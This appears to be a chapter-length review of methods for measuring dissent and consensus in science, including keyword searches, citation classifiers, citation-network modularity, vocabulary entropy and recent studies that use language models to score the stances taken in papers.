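The same word can signal dissent in one field and name an object of study in another. Political scientists write about debates and conflicts, mathematicians disprove conjectures, and survey researchers ask people whether they "strongly disagree". The team excluded phrases such as "parliamentary debate", but the search still matched many others like it. One of the papers with the most apparent disagreements was about using debates as a teaching method. The search also matched citations to an author whose surname is Debat.

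A reviewer who checked the matches from the journal *Electoral Studies* judged 37 per cent of them to be false. Lamers and colleagues maintain that such errors are a small minority overall. Both can be right, because the team tested its queries on sentences from all fields together, and errors may be far more common than average in a single field. Anyone looking for premature consensus is usually studying one field, and should read a sample of its matches before trusting the count.

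Lamers and colleagues did find some evidence that their measure works in general. Authors should seldom disagree with themselves, and the dissent rate was 2.4 times as high when they cited other people's work as when they cited their own.

### Learning from labelled examples

Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, examined the 762,355 citations in 15,731 articles that the *Journal of Immunology* published between 1998 and 2007. Immunologists read 15,000 of the citations and marked as negative any that reported a failure to replicate the cited work or an inconsistency with it. A program then learned which words and grammatical features tended to occur in the negative citations, and used them to classify the rest.

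Catalini and colleagues' classifier labelled 18,304 citations as negative, or 2.4 per cent. This is about eight times the rate that Lamers and colleagues found across all fields, and much of the gap must come from the method. Catalini and colleagues also classified 2,860 citations from mathematics papers in the journal *PLOS ONE* by hand, and found 1.7 per cent to be negative. That is nearly 30 times the rate that Lamers and colleagues found for mathematics and computer science by searching for phrases. The samples differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

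The measured rate of dissent also depends on the unit counted. Only 2.4 per cent of the immunologists' citations were negative, but 31 per cent of the articles contained at least one. Lamers and colleagues found disagreement in 0.31 per cent of citing sentences, but in 3.5 per cent of papers and nearly a quarter of review articles. An author can devote a whole paper to attacking a hypothesis and still write dozens of citing sentences that dispute nothing. The rate of dissent per sentence therefore cannot be substituted for the share of papers that dissent, which the ulcer and climate counts reported.

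Only about 7 per cent of the papers the immunologists cited received a negative citation, and those papers typically had more citations than the others. Criticism was most likely in the first few years after publication. It also focused on findings, with 84 per cent of negative citations appearing in the results and discussion sections, compared with 42 per cent of other citations. Articles that criticised earlier work were cited about as often as those that did not, so criticism was not just a way for marginal authors to get noticed.

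### Scite's labels

Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021) tried to count dissent across all of science with scite, a commercial index that uses a deep-learning model to label citations. A citation is supporting if the citing sentence gives evidence for the cited work, contrasting if it gives evidence against it, and mentioning if it does neither. An earlier version of their paper called the contrasting label "disputing". By 2021 the index held more than 880 million classified citations. On average, 92.6 per cent were mentioning, 6.5 per cent supporting and 0.8 per cent contrasting.

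Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, tested these labels on an unusual sample. They had collected 324 references to retracted pharmacy papers in systematic reviews, which are articles that gather and assess all the evidence on a question. Scite had classified only 98 of these references. It lacked the full text for most of the others, or had no record of the citation. The authors then classified the 98 themselves:

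| Label | Scite | Human readers | Labelled the same by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2 | 42 | 2 |
| Mentioning | 96 | 39 | 39 |
| Contrasting | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Precision is the share of items given a label that are labelled correctly. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of items deserving a label that receive it. Scite labelled two citations as supporting, both correctly, so its precision for supporting citations was 100 per cent, but its recall was about 5 per cent. Its recall for contrasting citations was zero. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a program with even a one-in-six chance of catching each contrasting citation would miss all 17 less than 5 per cent of the time.

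The test is somewhat unfair to scite, though, because the two define their categories differently. Bakker and colleagues called a citation supporting if the review had included the retracted paper among its evidence without comment, and contrasting if the review mentioned the retraction or raised concerns. Scite's model classifies a citation by whether the few sentences around it give evidence for or against a finding, so a sentence noting that a paper was retracted might not count as contrary evidence. The sample was also small, and retraction is rare. Scite's low rate of contrasting citations is still not good evidence that a field lacks dissent, although the test doesn't show that scite misses all criticism.

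### When most of the flagged sentences are false

Even an accurate classifier has trouble with something as rare as dissent. Suppose that 0.3 per cent of citing sentences dissent, and that a classifier flags 90 per cent of those (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest (a specificity of 99 per cent). Nearly four in five of the sentences it flags would then not be dissent.

Of 100,000 sentences, 300 express dissent, and the classifier flags 270 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,700, which is 997. That makes 1,267 flagged sentences, or 1.27 per cent of the total, and only about a fifth of them express dissent. There are so many false alarms because there are over 300 ordinary sentences for each dissenting one.

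This also hides change. If researchers stop objecting and true dissent halves, the number of false alarms stays almost the same:

| True dissent rate | Real dissent flagged | False alarms | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 270 | 997 | 1.27% | 21% |
| 0.15% | 135 | 999 | 1.13% | 12% |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00% | 0 |

When dissent halves, the classifier's flagged rate falls by only about a tenth. Even if dissent disappeared, the rate would still be 1 per cent.

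A researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives (1.267% − 1%) / (0.90 − 0.01), which is 0.30 per cent, the right answer. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 1.2 per cent instead of 1, the same flagged rate implies true dissent of less than 0.08 per cent, about a quarter of the first estimate. Somebody would have to check roughly 10,000 ordinary sentences by hand to tell those two false-alarm rates apart with reasonable confidence. They would have to repeat this for each field and period, because the false-alarm rate changes with the vocabulary, and a sudden fashion for papers about debates could otherwise look like a revival of dissent.

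The problem is smaller when dissent is more common or the classifier is more specific. If specificity were 99.9 per cent in the first example, nearly three quarters of the flagged sentences would express real dissent. Halving true dissent would then lower the flagged rate from 0.37 to 0.23 per cent.

Lamers and colleagues partly avoided the problem by checking the sentences their queries had matched. This measures precision directly, so they did not need to know the specificity, but it doesn't show how much dissent the queries missed. To estimate that, they would have had to read sentences drawn at random from the whole corpus. If the true rate of dissent were 0.3 per cent, a sample of 10,000 sentences would contain only about 30 cases.

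### Why researchers seldom write criticism down

The simplest reason for low dissent rates is that scientists cite most papers for purposes other than criticism, such as crediting a method or giving background. They may also agree with most of what they cite. But there are reasons to expect little written criticism even in a field where many people have doubts.

Researchers often ignore work they think is weak. Publishing an objection takes effort and draws attention to its target, so they mostly object to papers that others are already reading. This fits the finding that negative citations in immunology went to prominent papers. A reviewer of Lamers and colleagues' paper remarked that not citing a work can be a stronger sign of disagreement than citing it critically. Counting citing sentences cannot detect this kind of disagreement, such as when most ulcer researchers of the 1940s ignored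 the bacterial hypothesis.

Courtesy probably matters too, although the evidence is mixed. Catalini and colleagues found that negative citations were less likely to come from scientists who worked within 150 miles of one of the cited authors. They suggest that criticising a local colleague in print may have social consequences, and that neighbours can raise objections in person. But negative citations were more likely to come from former co-authors and from co-authors' co-authors. Those people know the work best, and their knowledge seems to outweigh any reluctance to offend. The same pattern could arise without courtesy if scientists who work near each other but never collaborate tend to study unrelated things.

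A formal rebuttal takes more work than a critical sentence. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, collected more than 3,000 critical letters, short articles that journals publish to criticise a recent paper. In the sample they read, most critics had done substantial work, such as a partial replication or an analysis of new data. The critic must then persuade an editor to publish the letter. Editors may favour letters about popular papers, and Chen and colleagues had no data on rejected letters, so their study cannot show how much criticism went unpublished.

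The letters tended to criticize prominent papers. The average paper criticized in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* ranked at about the 68th percentile of its journal for early citations, and in *Physical Review Letters* at the 54th. If critics had picked papers at random, the average would have been the 50th. Chen and colleagues think the best explanation is that the more people read a paper, the more likely one of them is to find a fault and write in.

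These habits all lower the dissent rate, whether or not the leading hypothesis is well supported. They also tend to concentrate criticism on a few famous papers. Researchers could object repeatedly to one famous experiment while hundreds of lesser-known papers that assume the same hypothesis attract no comment.

### What happens after a rebuttal

Critics also have little measurable effect on the papers and authors they criticise. Chen and colleagues matched each criticised paper with a similar one from the same journal and field that had received no letter, and compared how their citations grew over the next three years. They found no significant difference in *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings* or *Physical Review Letters*. In the other physics journals they studied, the criticised papers did very slightly better, but the difference was weak enough that it could be chance. The criticised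 authors' careers did not measurably suffer either.

Most people who cited the criticised papers may not have known about the letters. In the first years after a letter appeared, only about 10 per cent of the papers that cited its target in the general journals also cited the letter, and about 15 per cent in the physics journals. These shares later fell. Researchers who cited both tended to work on subjects close to the original paper's. Specialists may have known about a problem while researchers further away kept relying on the result, but some scientists may also have read a letter and not cited it because they found it unconvincing.

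The comparison is probably a little biased towards finding no effect. When Chen and colleagues checked recent letters by hand, only 65 per cent of those in the *Proceedings* were valid criticisms, and harmless letters would dilute the effect of damaging ones. But studies using other methods found much the same. Catalini and colleagues saw only a small drop in citations to negatively cited papers, and it took eight years or more to appear. Lamers and colleagues found that papers received an average of 3.03 citations in the year after they first figured in a disagreement, against an expected 3.08. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examined replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Other authors hardly cited the comments, and citations to the original papers did not change even when a comment identified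 a substantive problem.

The best-known study of rebuttals, by Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn (2011), is also one of the smallest. It covered seven fisheries papers, all from *Nature* or *Science*, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011). F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) reports that the seven papers received 2,982 citations and their 24 rebuttals received 323. The originals averaged 17 times as many citations a year as the rebuttals, and the rebuttals did not change how often people cited the originals.

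Banobi and her colleagues also looked at what the citing authors wrote. The blog post *Is science failing to self police* (2011) reports that those who cited a rebuttal tended to be more critical of the original paper. Rebuttals may persuade the people who read them, or people who already doubt a claim may go looking for rebuttals. The researchers wanted journals to link rebuttals prominently to the papers they criticise, which would help only if rebuttals persuade at least some readers.

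Researchers can keep citing a paper for reasons other than its most disputed claim, so continued citation does not prove that the claim has survived. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 papers that cited a 2006 paper on the loss of marine biodiversity, which had become notorious for projecting that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048. Only 11 per cent of the citing papers referred to that projection. Another 39 per cent referred to the collapse of fisheries in general, and 40 per cent to biodiversity and the benefits that ecosystems provide. The projection came up more often in papers published soon after the original.

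## Can citation patterns and shared vocabulary show that a question has closed?

Some researchers try to detect consensus by looking only at which papers cite which, not at what authors think of the papers they cite. They reason that rival camps mostly build on their own side's work, so the literature on an open question falls into separate clusters. Once the question closes, everyone builds on the same results and the clusters merge.

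The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman turned this idea into a measurement in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010). They started from Bruno Latour's "black box", a claim that scientists use without re-examining it. As consensus forms, they argue, a field's internal divisions matter less to the overall pattern of citations. They wanted a procedure that needs no expert judgement, which is sensible because the experts on a disputed question are often parties to the dispute.

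*Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (2015), a later application by jimi adams and Ryan Light, describes the procedure. The researcher searches a database for papers on the question. For the claim that sunlight causes cancer, Shwed and Bearman combined words such as "solar" and "tanning" with words such as "cancer" and "melanoma". The researcher then links each paper to the papers in the set that it cites, building a separate network for each successive period. A program divides each network into groups with many links inside them and few between them, and calculates its modularity, which measures how strong the division is. Shwed and Bearman treat modularity that falls and then stays low as a sign of consensus.

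### Calculating modularity

Modularity, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004, compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share that chance would put there:

Q = sum over all groups of [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, and L is the number inside the group. The sum of the link counts of the papers in the group is d, so a link inside the group counts twice. Every link has two ends, so d/(2m) is the group's share of all link ends. Its square is the chance that a link placed at random would have both ends in the group.

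Suppose that six papers form two camps of three. Within each camp, every paper has a link to the other two, which makes a triangle, and a single link joins the camps. The network then has seven links. Each camp has three links inside it and seven link ends (six from the triangle and one from the link to the other camp), so

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.857 − 0.5 ≈ 0.36

If there are four links between the camps instead of one, the network has ten links, and each camp has ten link ends:

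Q = 2 × [3/10 − (10/20)²] = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.10

The triangles haven't changed, but they now stand out much less from the rest of the network. In both cases, no other way of dividing the six papers gives a higher score.

Modularity also depends on how many papers the network contains, so Shwed and Bearman divide it by the logarithm of that number. Some correction is necessary, but this one can lower the score even when modularity hasn't changed. If a literature grows from 100 papers to 10,000 and its modularity stays the same, the corrected score halves, because the logarithm of 10,000 is twice the logarithm of 100. Most literatures grow, so it is worth checking the uncorrected curve before drawing conclusions from a decline.

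The score also depends on the number of groups. Two equal groups with no links between them score 0.5, while ten such groups score 0.9. A field split between two camps that ignore each other can therefore score lower than a field with ten specialities and no dispute.

The formula also ignores the direction of citations, although a paper can normally cite only earlier ones. *On the Stability of Community Detection Algorithms on Longitudinal Citation Data* (2009) warns that grouping methods developed for social networks may not work well on citation networks for this reason.

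### Spirals, cycles and flat lines

Shwed and Bearman tried their method on questions whose answers are now considered facts, including whether smoking causes cancer (it does) and whether coffee does (it doesn't). There were six such questions, according to the project's grant report, reproduced in the database Grantome. Shwed and Bearman also tried the method on two questions they described in 2010 as contested: whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism.

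Shwed and Bearman found three kinds of trajectory. In a spiral, researchers quickly resolve an early rivalry and move on to new questions that build on the answer. Modularity starts high, drops and stays low, because the growing number of papers all connect to a common core. Climate change research followed this path. In a cyclical trajectory, researchers keep returning to the old question, as they did with smoking in the 1950s. In a flat trajectory, the field changes little while responding to critics from outside, which is how Shwed and Bearman describe research on autism and vaccines.

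As a check, they compared the curves with the dates on which official bodies had declared a question settled, and the match was loose. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 1995 report and a 1997 report on sunlight by the International Agency for Research on Cancer came soon after the steep part of the decline. But the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking came before modularity had settled at a low level, and the climate panel's 2007 report came long after. An official report can also speed up a consensus, as adams and Light point out, so the two dates are not independent. The comparison suggests that modularity tracks something real in these literatures, but it is too rough to date a consensus to within a few years.

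A more basic problem is that a field will draw together around a common core and produce a spiral whether it closes a question too early or at the right time. The measure can also miss an agreement to exclude an idea. The ulcer specialists of the 1940s may well have formed separate clusters around the causes they favoured, but the bacterial hypothesis had too few papers to form its own cluster, so its exclusion would not have affected the score.

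### When the links are criticisms

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that Shwed and Bearman treat every citation as supportive. Suppose that the links between the two camps in the toy network are all criticisms. As their number rises from one to four, the disagreement grows, but modularity falls from 0.36 to 0.10, exactly as it would if the camps were moving toward agreement.

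Bruggeman and colleagues extended modularity to allow for negative links, so that a criticism counts against placing two papers in the same group. One common version of such a signed score combines two amounts: how far the supporting links inside groups exceed what chance would produce, and how far the critical links inside groups fall short of it. In the toy network, the two scores diverge as the quarrel grows:

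| Critical links between the camps | Ordinary modularity | Signed modularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Vincent Traag's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms and Dynamical Models for Communities and Reputation in Social Networks*, describes how he and his colleagues tested whether this happens in real literatures. They used Shwed and Bearman's own data on sunlight and cancer, and collected a similar set of papers on smoking and cancer. Finding the real criticisms would have meant reading thousands of papers, so they instead relabelled a random 5 or 10 per cent of the links as negative, regrouped the papers with the signed method, and compared the new groups with the old ones. They did this 100 times for each year. Even with 5 per cent of the links relabelled, the groups could change more than they did when the program was rerun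 on the original data.

This test is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, both percentages are well above the dissent rates that Lamers and colleagues and Catalini and colleagues measured in journals. The rate may be much higher in the middle of a dispute, though, and Traag argues that real criticisms would have a larger effect than random ones because they tend to run between particular groups. Second, the test measures which papers are grouped together, whereas Shwed and Bearman draw their conclusions from how sharply the network divides, which could stay much the same even if papers changed groups.

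Traag and his colleagues have better evidence about what the groups represent. For the smoking papers, they looked for words that were common in the abstracts of one group and rare in the others. The twelve largest groups turned out to be specialities. Some studied one type of cancer, such as lung, breast or pancreatic, and others studied a particular gene or two cancer-causing chemicals in tobacco smoke. They do not look like camps that disagreed about whether smoking causes cancer. If this is typical, high modularity mostly shows that researchers are working on different things, and a fall in modularity may show only that their subjects have moved closer together.

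The third test used a debate outside science. Justus Uitermark had coded the references to people and organisations in 149 long articles about the integration of minorities, published in two Dutch newspapers between May 2002 and November 2004. Of 1,779 references, 318 were positive, 531 negative and the rest neutral. When the team left out the neutral references and treated the rest as positive, the program found several fairly dense groups. When they separated praise from criticism, most of the network fell into two large camps. One was mostly writers who opposed the stigmatisation of Islam and of minorities, and most of the other saw mass migration and radical Islam as a threat. The two camps often referred to each other, usually to disagree.

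Newspaper commentators attack each other far more openly than scientists do, so this debate is a poor guide to how much criticism journals contain. But Shwed and Bearman's reading of modularity depends on opponents ignoring each other, and the debate shows that they do not always do so. The immunology study also suggests this, since scientists there were more likely to criticise their former co-authors.

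### Who was right?

Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, replied that their critics had misunderstood the role that groups play in the procedure. They also called the proposed remedy, sorting citations into positive and negative, self-defeating because it requires expert evaluation. Their method was designed to avoid such evaluation, which they thought would make an unbiased assessment impossible.

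The first part of the reply is a fair answer to the relabelling test, but not to the toy network, where modularity falls even though the groups stay the same.

The second part is less convincing. A method that needs no experts is useful only if it gives the right answer, and in practice someone still has to judge content when choosing the search terms and deciding what a flat curve means. In their reply, Shwed and Bearman describe the critiques in the vaccine debate as irrelevant and external, which they could not have learned from the citation network.

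The best defence of the method is probably that criticism is too rare in most journals to affect the modularity score. That may well be true in ordinary fields, but it is least likely in a field in open dispute, where a measure of consensus also has to work. Testing the method on a literature in which two sides are known to have cited each other heavily for years would settle much of this. The geologists' dispute over the ancient crust beneath northern China might be suitable. If modularity stayed low throughout that dispute, the method would have wrongly indicated a consensus.

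Modularity can also change when nobody has changed their mind. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, linked papers that cite the same works and found that modularity generally rose. The rise was interrupted by a sharp drop in both journals after they began to label their articles by something like discipline, a change that is very unlikely to have settled a question about HIV. Patents on virgin olive oil are an even clearer example. Modularity in a network of their classification codes fell from 0.50 in 1990–2004 to 0.35 in 2005–2014. *From processing-centered innovation to analytical diversification* interprets this as separate areas of technology becoming more connected, which is the natural reading because the network contains no scientific claim for anyone to accept or dispute.

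### The children of same-sex parents

In their application, adams and Light examined a question that had come before the US Supreme Court. In 2013, while the court was hearing two cases about same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia remarked that sociologists disagreed considerably about whether being raised by a same-sex couple harms a child. Professional associations had told the court that it makes no difference.

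To find out whether the literature had reached a consensus, adams and Light searched the Web of Science for papers that mentioned parents together with terms such as "same-sex", "gay" or "lesbian". They removed papers with no citation links and the few from before 1966, which left about 19,500. They then built a network for each of a series of overlapping periods, the last ending in 2013. They based the length of each period on the typical age of the works that papers cited at the time.

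Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply until the mid-1990s and then stayed low. Shwed and Bearman call this pattern a spiral, and adams and Light concluded that the field had reached a consensus. When adams and Light used a second program to find the groups, they got similar results.

But the search also picked up many irrelevant papers. Some were about children who were gay. Others were twin studies limited to same-sex pairs, or compared children with the parent of their own sex. To see whether these papers had produced the result, adams and Light took the works cited in three briefs to the court and in a statement in the journal *Pediatrics*, and followed the citations outwards. One step gave them 523 papers, two steps 1,667 and three steps 2,912. All three networks showed the same fall, though it came later in those closer to the starting documents. From the late 1990s,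 their curves were almost identical to the original one.

This check is important because the full curve must mostly describe research on other subjects. The smaller networks are better evidence, but they have their own bias. Adams and Light started from documents that all claimed a consensus existed, and people making that claim had little reason to cite papers that suggested otherwise.

A falling curve cannot show what a field has agreed on, because it would look the same if researchers had all concluded that children of same-sex parents do worse. So Adams and Light read the most cited tenth of the papers from four periods. Those from the period ending in 1985 were mostly small interview studies with mixed results. By 1990, researchers were comparing lesbian mothers with other single mothers to separate the effect of a parent's sexuality from that of divorce, and had begun to find no differences.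 In the periods ending in 2000 and 2010, the overwhelming view was that there were no differences, and the few studies that reported any found advantages for the children of same-sex parents.

According to adams and Light, closure around a set of ideas is different from correctness, because a consensus can change. Mark Regnerus and Loren Marks had argued in 2012 that the consensus was premature because most of the studies behind it did not use samples representative of the population. In reply, adams and Light point out that anyone who calls a consensus premature has conceded that it exists. That is true, but it doesn't address whether the consensus was premature. They also cite Simon Cheng and Brian Powell's reanalysis of Regnerus's own survey, which used a population-based sample. The reanalysis found that the data, when analysed properly, support the "no differences" view. This answers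 the criticism at least in part, but it is evidence about children and does not come from the citation network.

Regnerus's paper is also a real example of the problem that worried Bruggeman and colleagues. According to adams and Light, several authors who accepted the consensus cited the paper only to debunk it. In a citation network, each of these citations ties the paper more closely to the mainstream. The effect was probably small here, since the paper appeared near the end of the period adams and Light studied, but a longer dispute could produce many such links.

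### Shared references

A simpler approach is to measure how much the papers in a field rely on the same references. In 2012, Jeppe Nicolaisen and Tove Faber Frandsen proposed a measure of consensus based on shared references. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, can show how concentrated the references are. It is 0 if every cited work receives the same number of citations, and it approaches 1 if a few works out of many receive nearly all of them. For four works, the index is 0 if each receives 25 citations and 0.72 if one receives 97 and the others receive one each.

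This measure doesn't depend on dividing a network into groups, but it shares the main weakness of modularity, which is that citing a paper doesn't always mean agreeing with it. Half of the authors who cite a popular paper may be attacking it, or using only a laboratory technique from it that both sides accept.

### Shared vocabulary

In *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016) used the words researchers write to compare how far whole disciplines share a framework in Kuhn's sense. Shwed and Bearman had not designed their method for this comparison, because some harmless disagreement is normal across any discipline. Earlier researchers had tried indirect measures, such as the share of journal pages taken up by graphs and the length of doctoral dissertations, on the theory that authors write less when they can take the fundamentals for granted.

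Evans and colleagues reasoned that a discipline with a shared framework will concentrate on the vocabulary of its central questions and methods, while competing schools will each use their own terms. They measured this with entropy, which is high when a discipline spreads its usage evenly over many words and low when a few words dominate:

consensus = 1 − H / log V, where H = −Σ p log p

Here p is one word's share of all the words in the text, the sum runs over every different word, and V is the number of different words. Dividing by log V, the highest entropy possible with that vocabulary, keeps the score between 0 and 1. A discipline that used only four words, all equally often, would score 0. If one word made up 70 per cent of the text and the others 10 per cent each, it would score 0.32.

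They applied the formula to the titles and abstracts of 167,959 articles from 1991 to 2011 in eight disciplines. The natural sciences and mathematics scored higher than the social sciences, and economics and psychology scored higher than sociology and political science. Academics rank these disciplines from "hard" to "soft" in roughly the same order. A separate measure of how quickly vocabulary changes fitted the expected order less well. Vocabulary changed faster in chemistry and biology than in physics, and faster in sociology and political science than in economics and psychology.

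Part of the difference in consensus scores may come from sample length. A longer text contains more rare words, which raise the maximum possible entropy faster than they raise the actual entropy, so longer texts tend to score higher. The physics sample was more than twenty times as long as the political science sample. Evans and colleagues got similar results with other samples, including broader ones, but anyone who uses the measure to follow a growing field should compare samples of equal length.

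Even with equal samples, a concentrated vocabulary shows only that researchers are discussing the same things. People have to use a hypothesis's terms to dispute it, so a fierce argument over whether acid causes ulcers would make the word "acid" common in the literature. People can also use the same term to mean different things, as the delegates in Cairo did with "family planning".

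## Can language models do the reading?

Large language models can read a text and judge what its author assumes, even when no particular word reveals it. They can also read far more papers than people can. A model could have read every abstract that Lynas and colleagues found, rather than just the sample they read. Early results suggest that models are fairly good at telling which hypothesis a field favours and much less reliable at recognising doubt about it.

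*Citations Are Late* (2026) compares this kind of reading with a keyword search as ways to tell whether papers in computational linguistics still rely on an established approach or have departed from it. Two people judged 97 abstracts, and the model gave the right label to 88 per cent of those to which the question applied. Among 56 abstracts that all contained the newer approach's vocabulary, a keyword did no better than chance at telling an abstract that relied on the old approach from one that had departed from it. A score based on the family of methods in each paper ranked such pairs correctly 79 per cent of the time.

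### A field that has not agreed

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tested language models on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* In conventional superconductors, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. Physicists still disagree about what binds them in high-temperature superconductors. These materials are therefore a useful test, because a method that reported a consensus about them would be wrong.

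The team collected 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. A program grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine competing mechanisms. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive), using about 25 expert-labelled examples as a guide. Of the nearly 18,000 papers kept, 5,446 scored above zero for at least one mechanism. These papers supported 1.8 mechanisms on average.

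Crystal vibrations had most of the support as the mechanism of superconductivity until the late 1980s. Physicists then discovered the cuprates, copper compounds that superconduct at much higher temperatures, and support moved towards magnetic fluctuations and strong interactions between electrons. Vibrations gained support again in the early 2000s, after physicists discovered that magnesium diboride superconducts. Iron-based superconductors later strengthened the magnetic explanations. No single mechanism has prevailed, which matches what specialists say about their field.

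These shifts don't show that anyone changed their mind. Magnesium diboride gave physicists a new material to explain by vibrations, so support for vibrations could rise without anyone changing their view of cuprates. Cheng and colleagues recognise this problem and also report results separately for each family of materials.

They tested whether the scores were stable by rescoring 50 random papers with reworded instructions and abstracts, different levels of randomness in the output, and five different OpenAI models. Changing the model made the most difference, but the ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same. However, only about 30 per cent of the highly cited papers took a position, so a sample of 50 would contain about 15 that did, spread over nine mechanisms. The test also wouldn't detect a model that misreads a paper in the same way every time.

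Cheng and colleagues take it as evidence of the scores' accuracy that the overall patterns match what physicists expect. For example, papers that favour magnetic fluctuations often rely on neutron scattering, the standard way to observe them. This is reassuring, but a model that has learned physicists' expectations from its training data might reproduce them even where the papers are unclear.

The design also has a problem for anyone looking for premature consensus, because its scale has no score for rejection. A paper that argues against a mechanism gets the same zero as one that never mentions it, so the scores can measure a mechanism's dominance but not dissent from it.

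Second, selecting the most-cited papers may leave out dissenters. The rebuttals in the fisheries study were cited far less than the papers they criticised, so a citation cut-off would tend to keep the originals and drop the rebuttals. The effect may be smaller for criticism within ordinary research papers, since Catalini and colleagues found that immunology articles containing criticism were cited about as often as others. Selecting by citations also introduces hindsight, because papers on the winning side of an old dispute have had decades to collect citations. Adding a random sample of less-cited papers would show how much the selection matters.

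Cheng and colleagues also tried multiplying each paper's score by its citation count and giving more weight to newer techniques. That may be a reasonable way to map influence, but it would make neglected work count for even less.

### A stance that authors rarely state

In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) gave models the harder task of identifying a view that authors rarely state. Bayesian cognitive scientists describe perception and thought as calculations with probabilities. Some think the brain really performs these calculations (realism), while others treat them as a useful mathematical description (instrumentalism). Coders have to infer which view authors hold from how they write.

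One expert scored 251 relevant quotations from 15 articles from 0 to 100, on a scale divided into seven bands from "anti-realist" to "strong realist". The team used these scored quotations to develop and test a set of instructions. Models then extracted 6,858 quotations from 210 articles, and GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each scored all of them. Agreement between the three was about 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

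An earlier version of the instructions had produced slightly higher agreement because the models almost always chose the midpoint of a band. Each band also had four other scores, which the models could use to show how strongly a quotation fitted. Two models that picked the "weak realist" band, for example, would both give 19, however strong or weak the wording was. The team began rejecting changes to the instructions that pushed scores back to the midpoints, and under the final version the models used other scores for just over half of the quotations.

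The instructions had also hinted at the expected answer by naming "weak realist" as the default band and giving rough frequencies for the bands. A model that was unsure could follow these hints, which would increase both the agreement between models and the match with the researchers' expectations. Removing the hints lowered the agreement score by about 0.04. The same mistake would seriously damage a study of premature consensus. If the instructions said that most papers accept the leading hypothesis, the models might count unclear papers as supporting it and create the dominance they were supposed to measure.

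Both faults raised the agreement score, so nobody could have found them by watching the score alone. The expert found them by reading the instructions and samples of the output.

Even with the final instructions, agreement was poor for the quotations in the middle of the scale, many of them hedged or ambiguous:

| Where the quotations fell | Number | Agreement on the score | Agreement on the band |
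|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak realist" or "moderately realist" | 5,911 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| The three bands between them | 859 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| The two extreme bands | 88 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

Part of this drop comes from how the statistics are calculated. They compare the disagreement with the spread of the scores, and selecting the middle quotations leaves scores that are close together, while the two bands in the first row are far apart. But the language models also disagreed by larger amounts. When one model chose "weak realist", another was a quarter of a band away on average, compared with one and a half bands when one chose "agnostic". For example, one author wrote that a model's success "may be interpreted as an optimal adaptation of our perceptual system". Gemini scored this 15, GPT-5.1 23 and Claude 64.

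This weakness matters because researchers who are starting to doubt a hypothesis probably hedge before they reject it. Kucuk and colleagues suspect that human coders would also disagree about these passages, but they had only one expert, so they could not check.

The models' scores agreed much more closely for whole articles. Their average scores for the 210 articles correlated at 0.96 to 0.97, because each average covered about 33 quotations and many of the errors cancelled out. A single label per article would still hide a lot of variation, since about 60 per cent of the articles contained quotations from four or more of the seven bands.

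Averaging does not remove a consistent difference between models. GPT-5.1 scored quotations more than four points higher on average than the other two models did. The study's main finding, that articles on perception and movement scored 8.8 points higher than articles on higher cognition, holds whichever model is left out, because each model read both kinds of article. But changing models halfway through a study of trends could produce a false shift about half as large as that 8.8-point difference.

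### Finding criticism

Bruggeman and colleagues wanted citation networks to separate criticism from support, and Shwed and Bearman objected that experts would have to do the sorting. Language models can now do this sorting cheaply. In *Reading Between the Citations*, Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026) built a network with labelled links and wrote six reports from it for about 20 yuan, or a few US dollars.

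They started with ten well-known papers on identifying objects in three-dimensional scans, a computer vision task. They added highly cited papers that cited these ten or that these ten cited, for a total of 127. From each citing paper, they collected the paragraphs about each work it discussed. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max then summarised the claims in each passage about the cited work and labelled the passage as critique, adoption, benchmark (a comparison of performance) or neutral. A passage could have more than one of the first three labels.

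The result was 8,260 claims. Critique was the rarest label, with 723 claims, or about 9 per cent. The network can give each paper a polarity score:

polarity = (adopting claims − critical claims) / all claims

A paper with 20 adopting claims, 5 critical ones and 25 others would score (20 − 5)/50 = 0.3. The most adopted papers were often also the most criticised, which fits the earlier finding that critics choose prominent targets.

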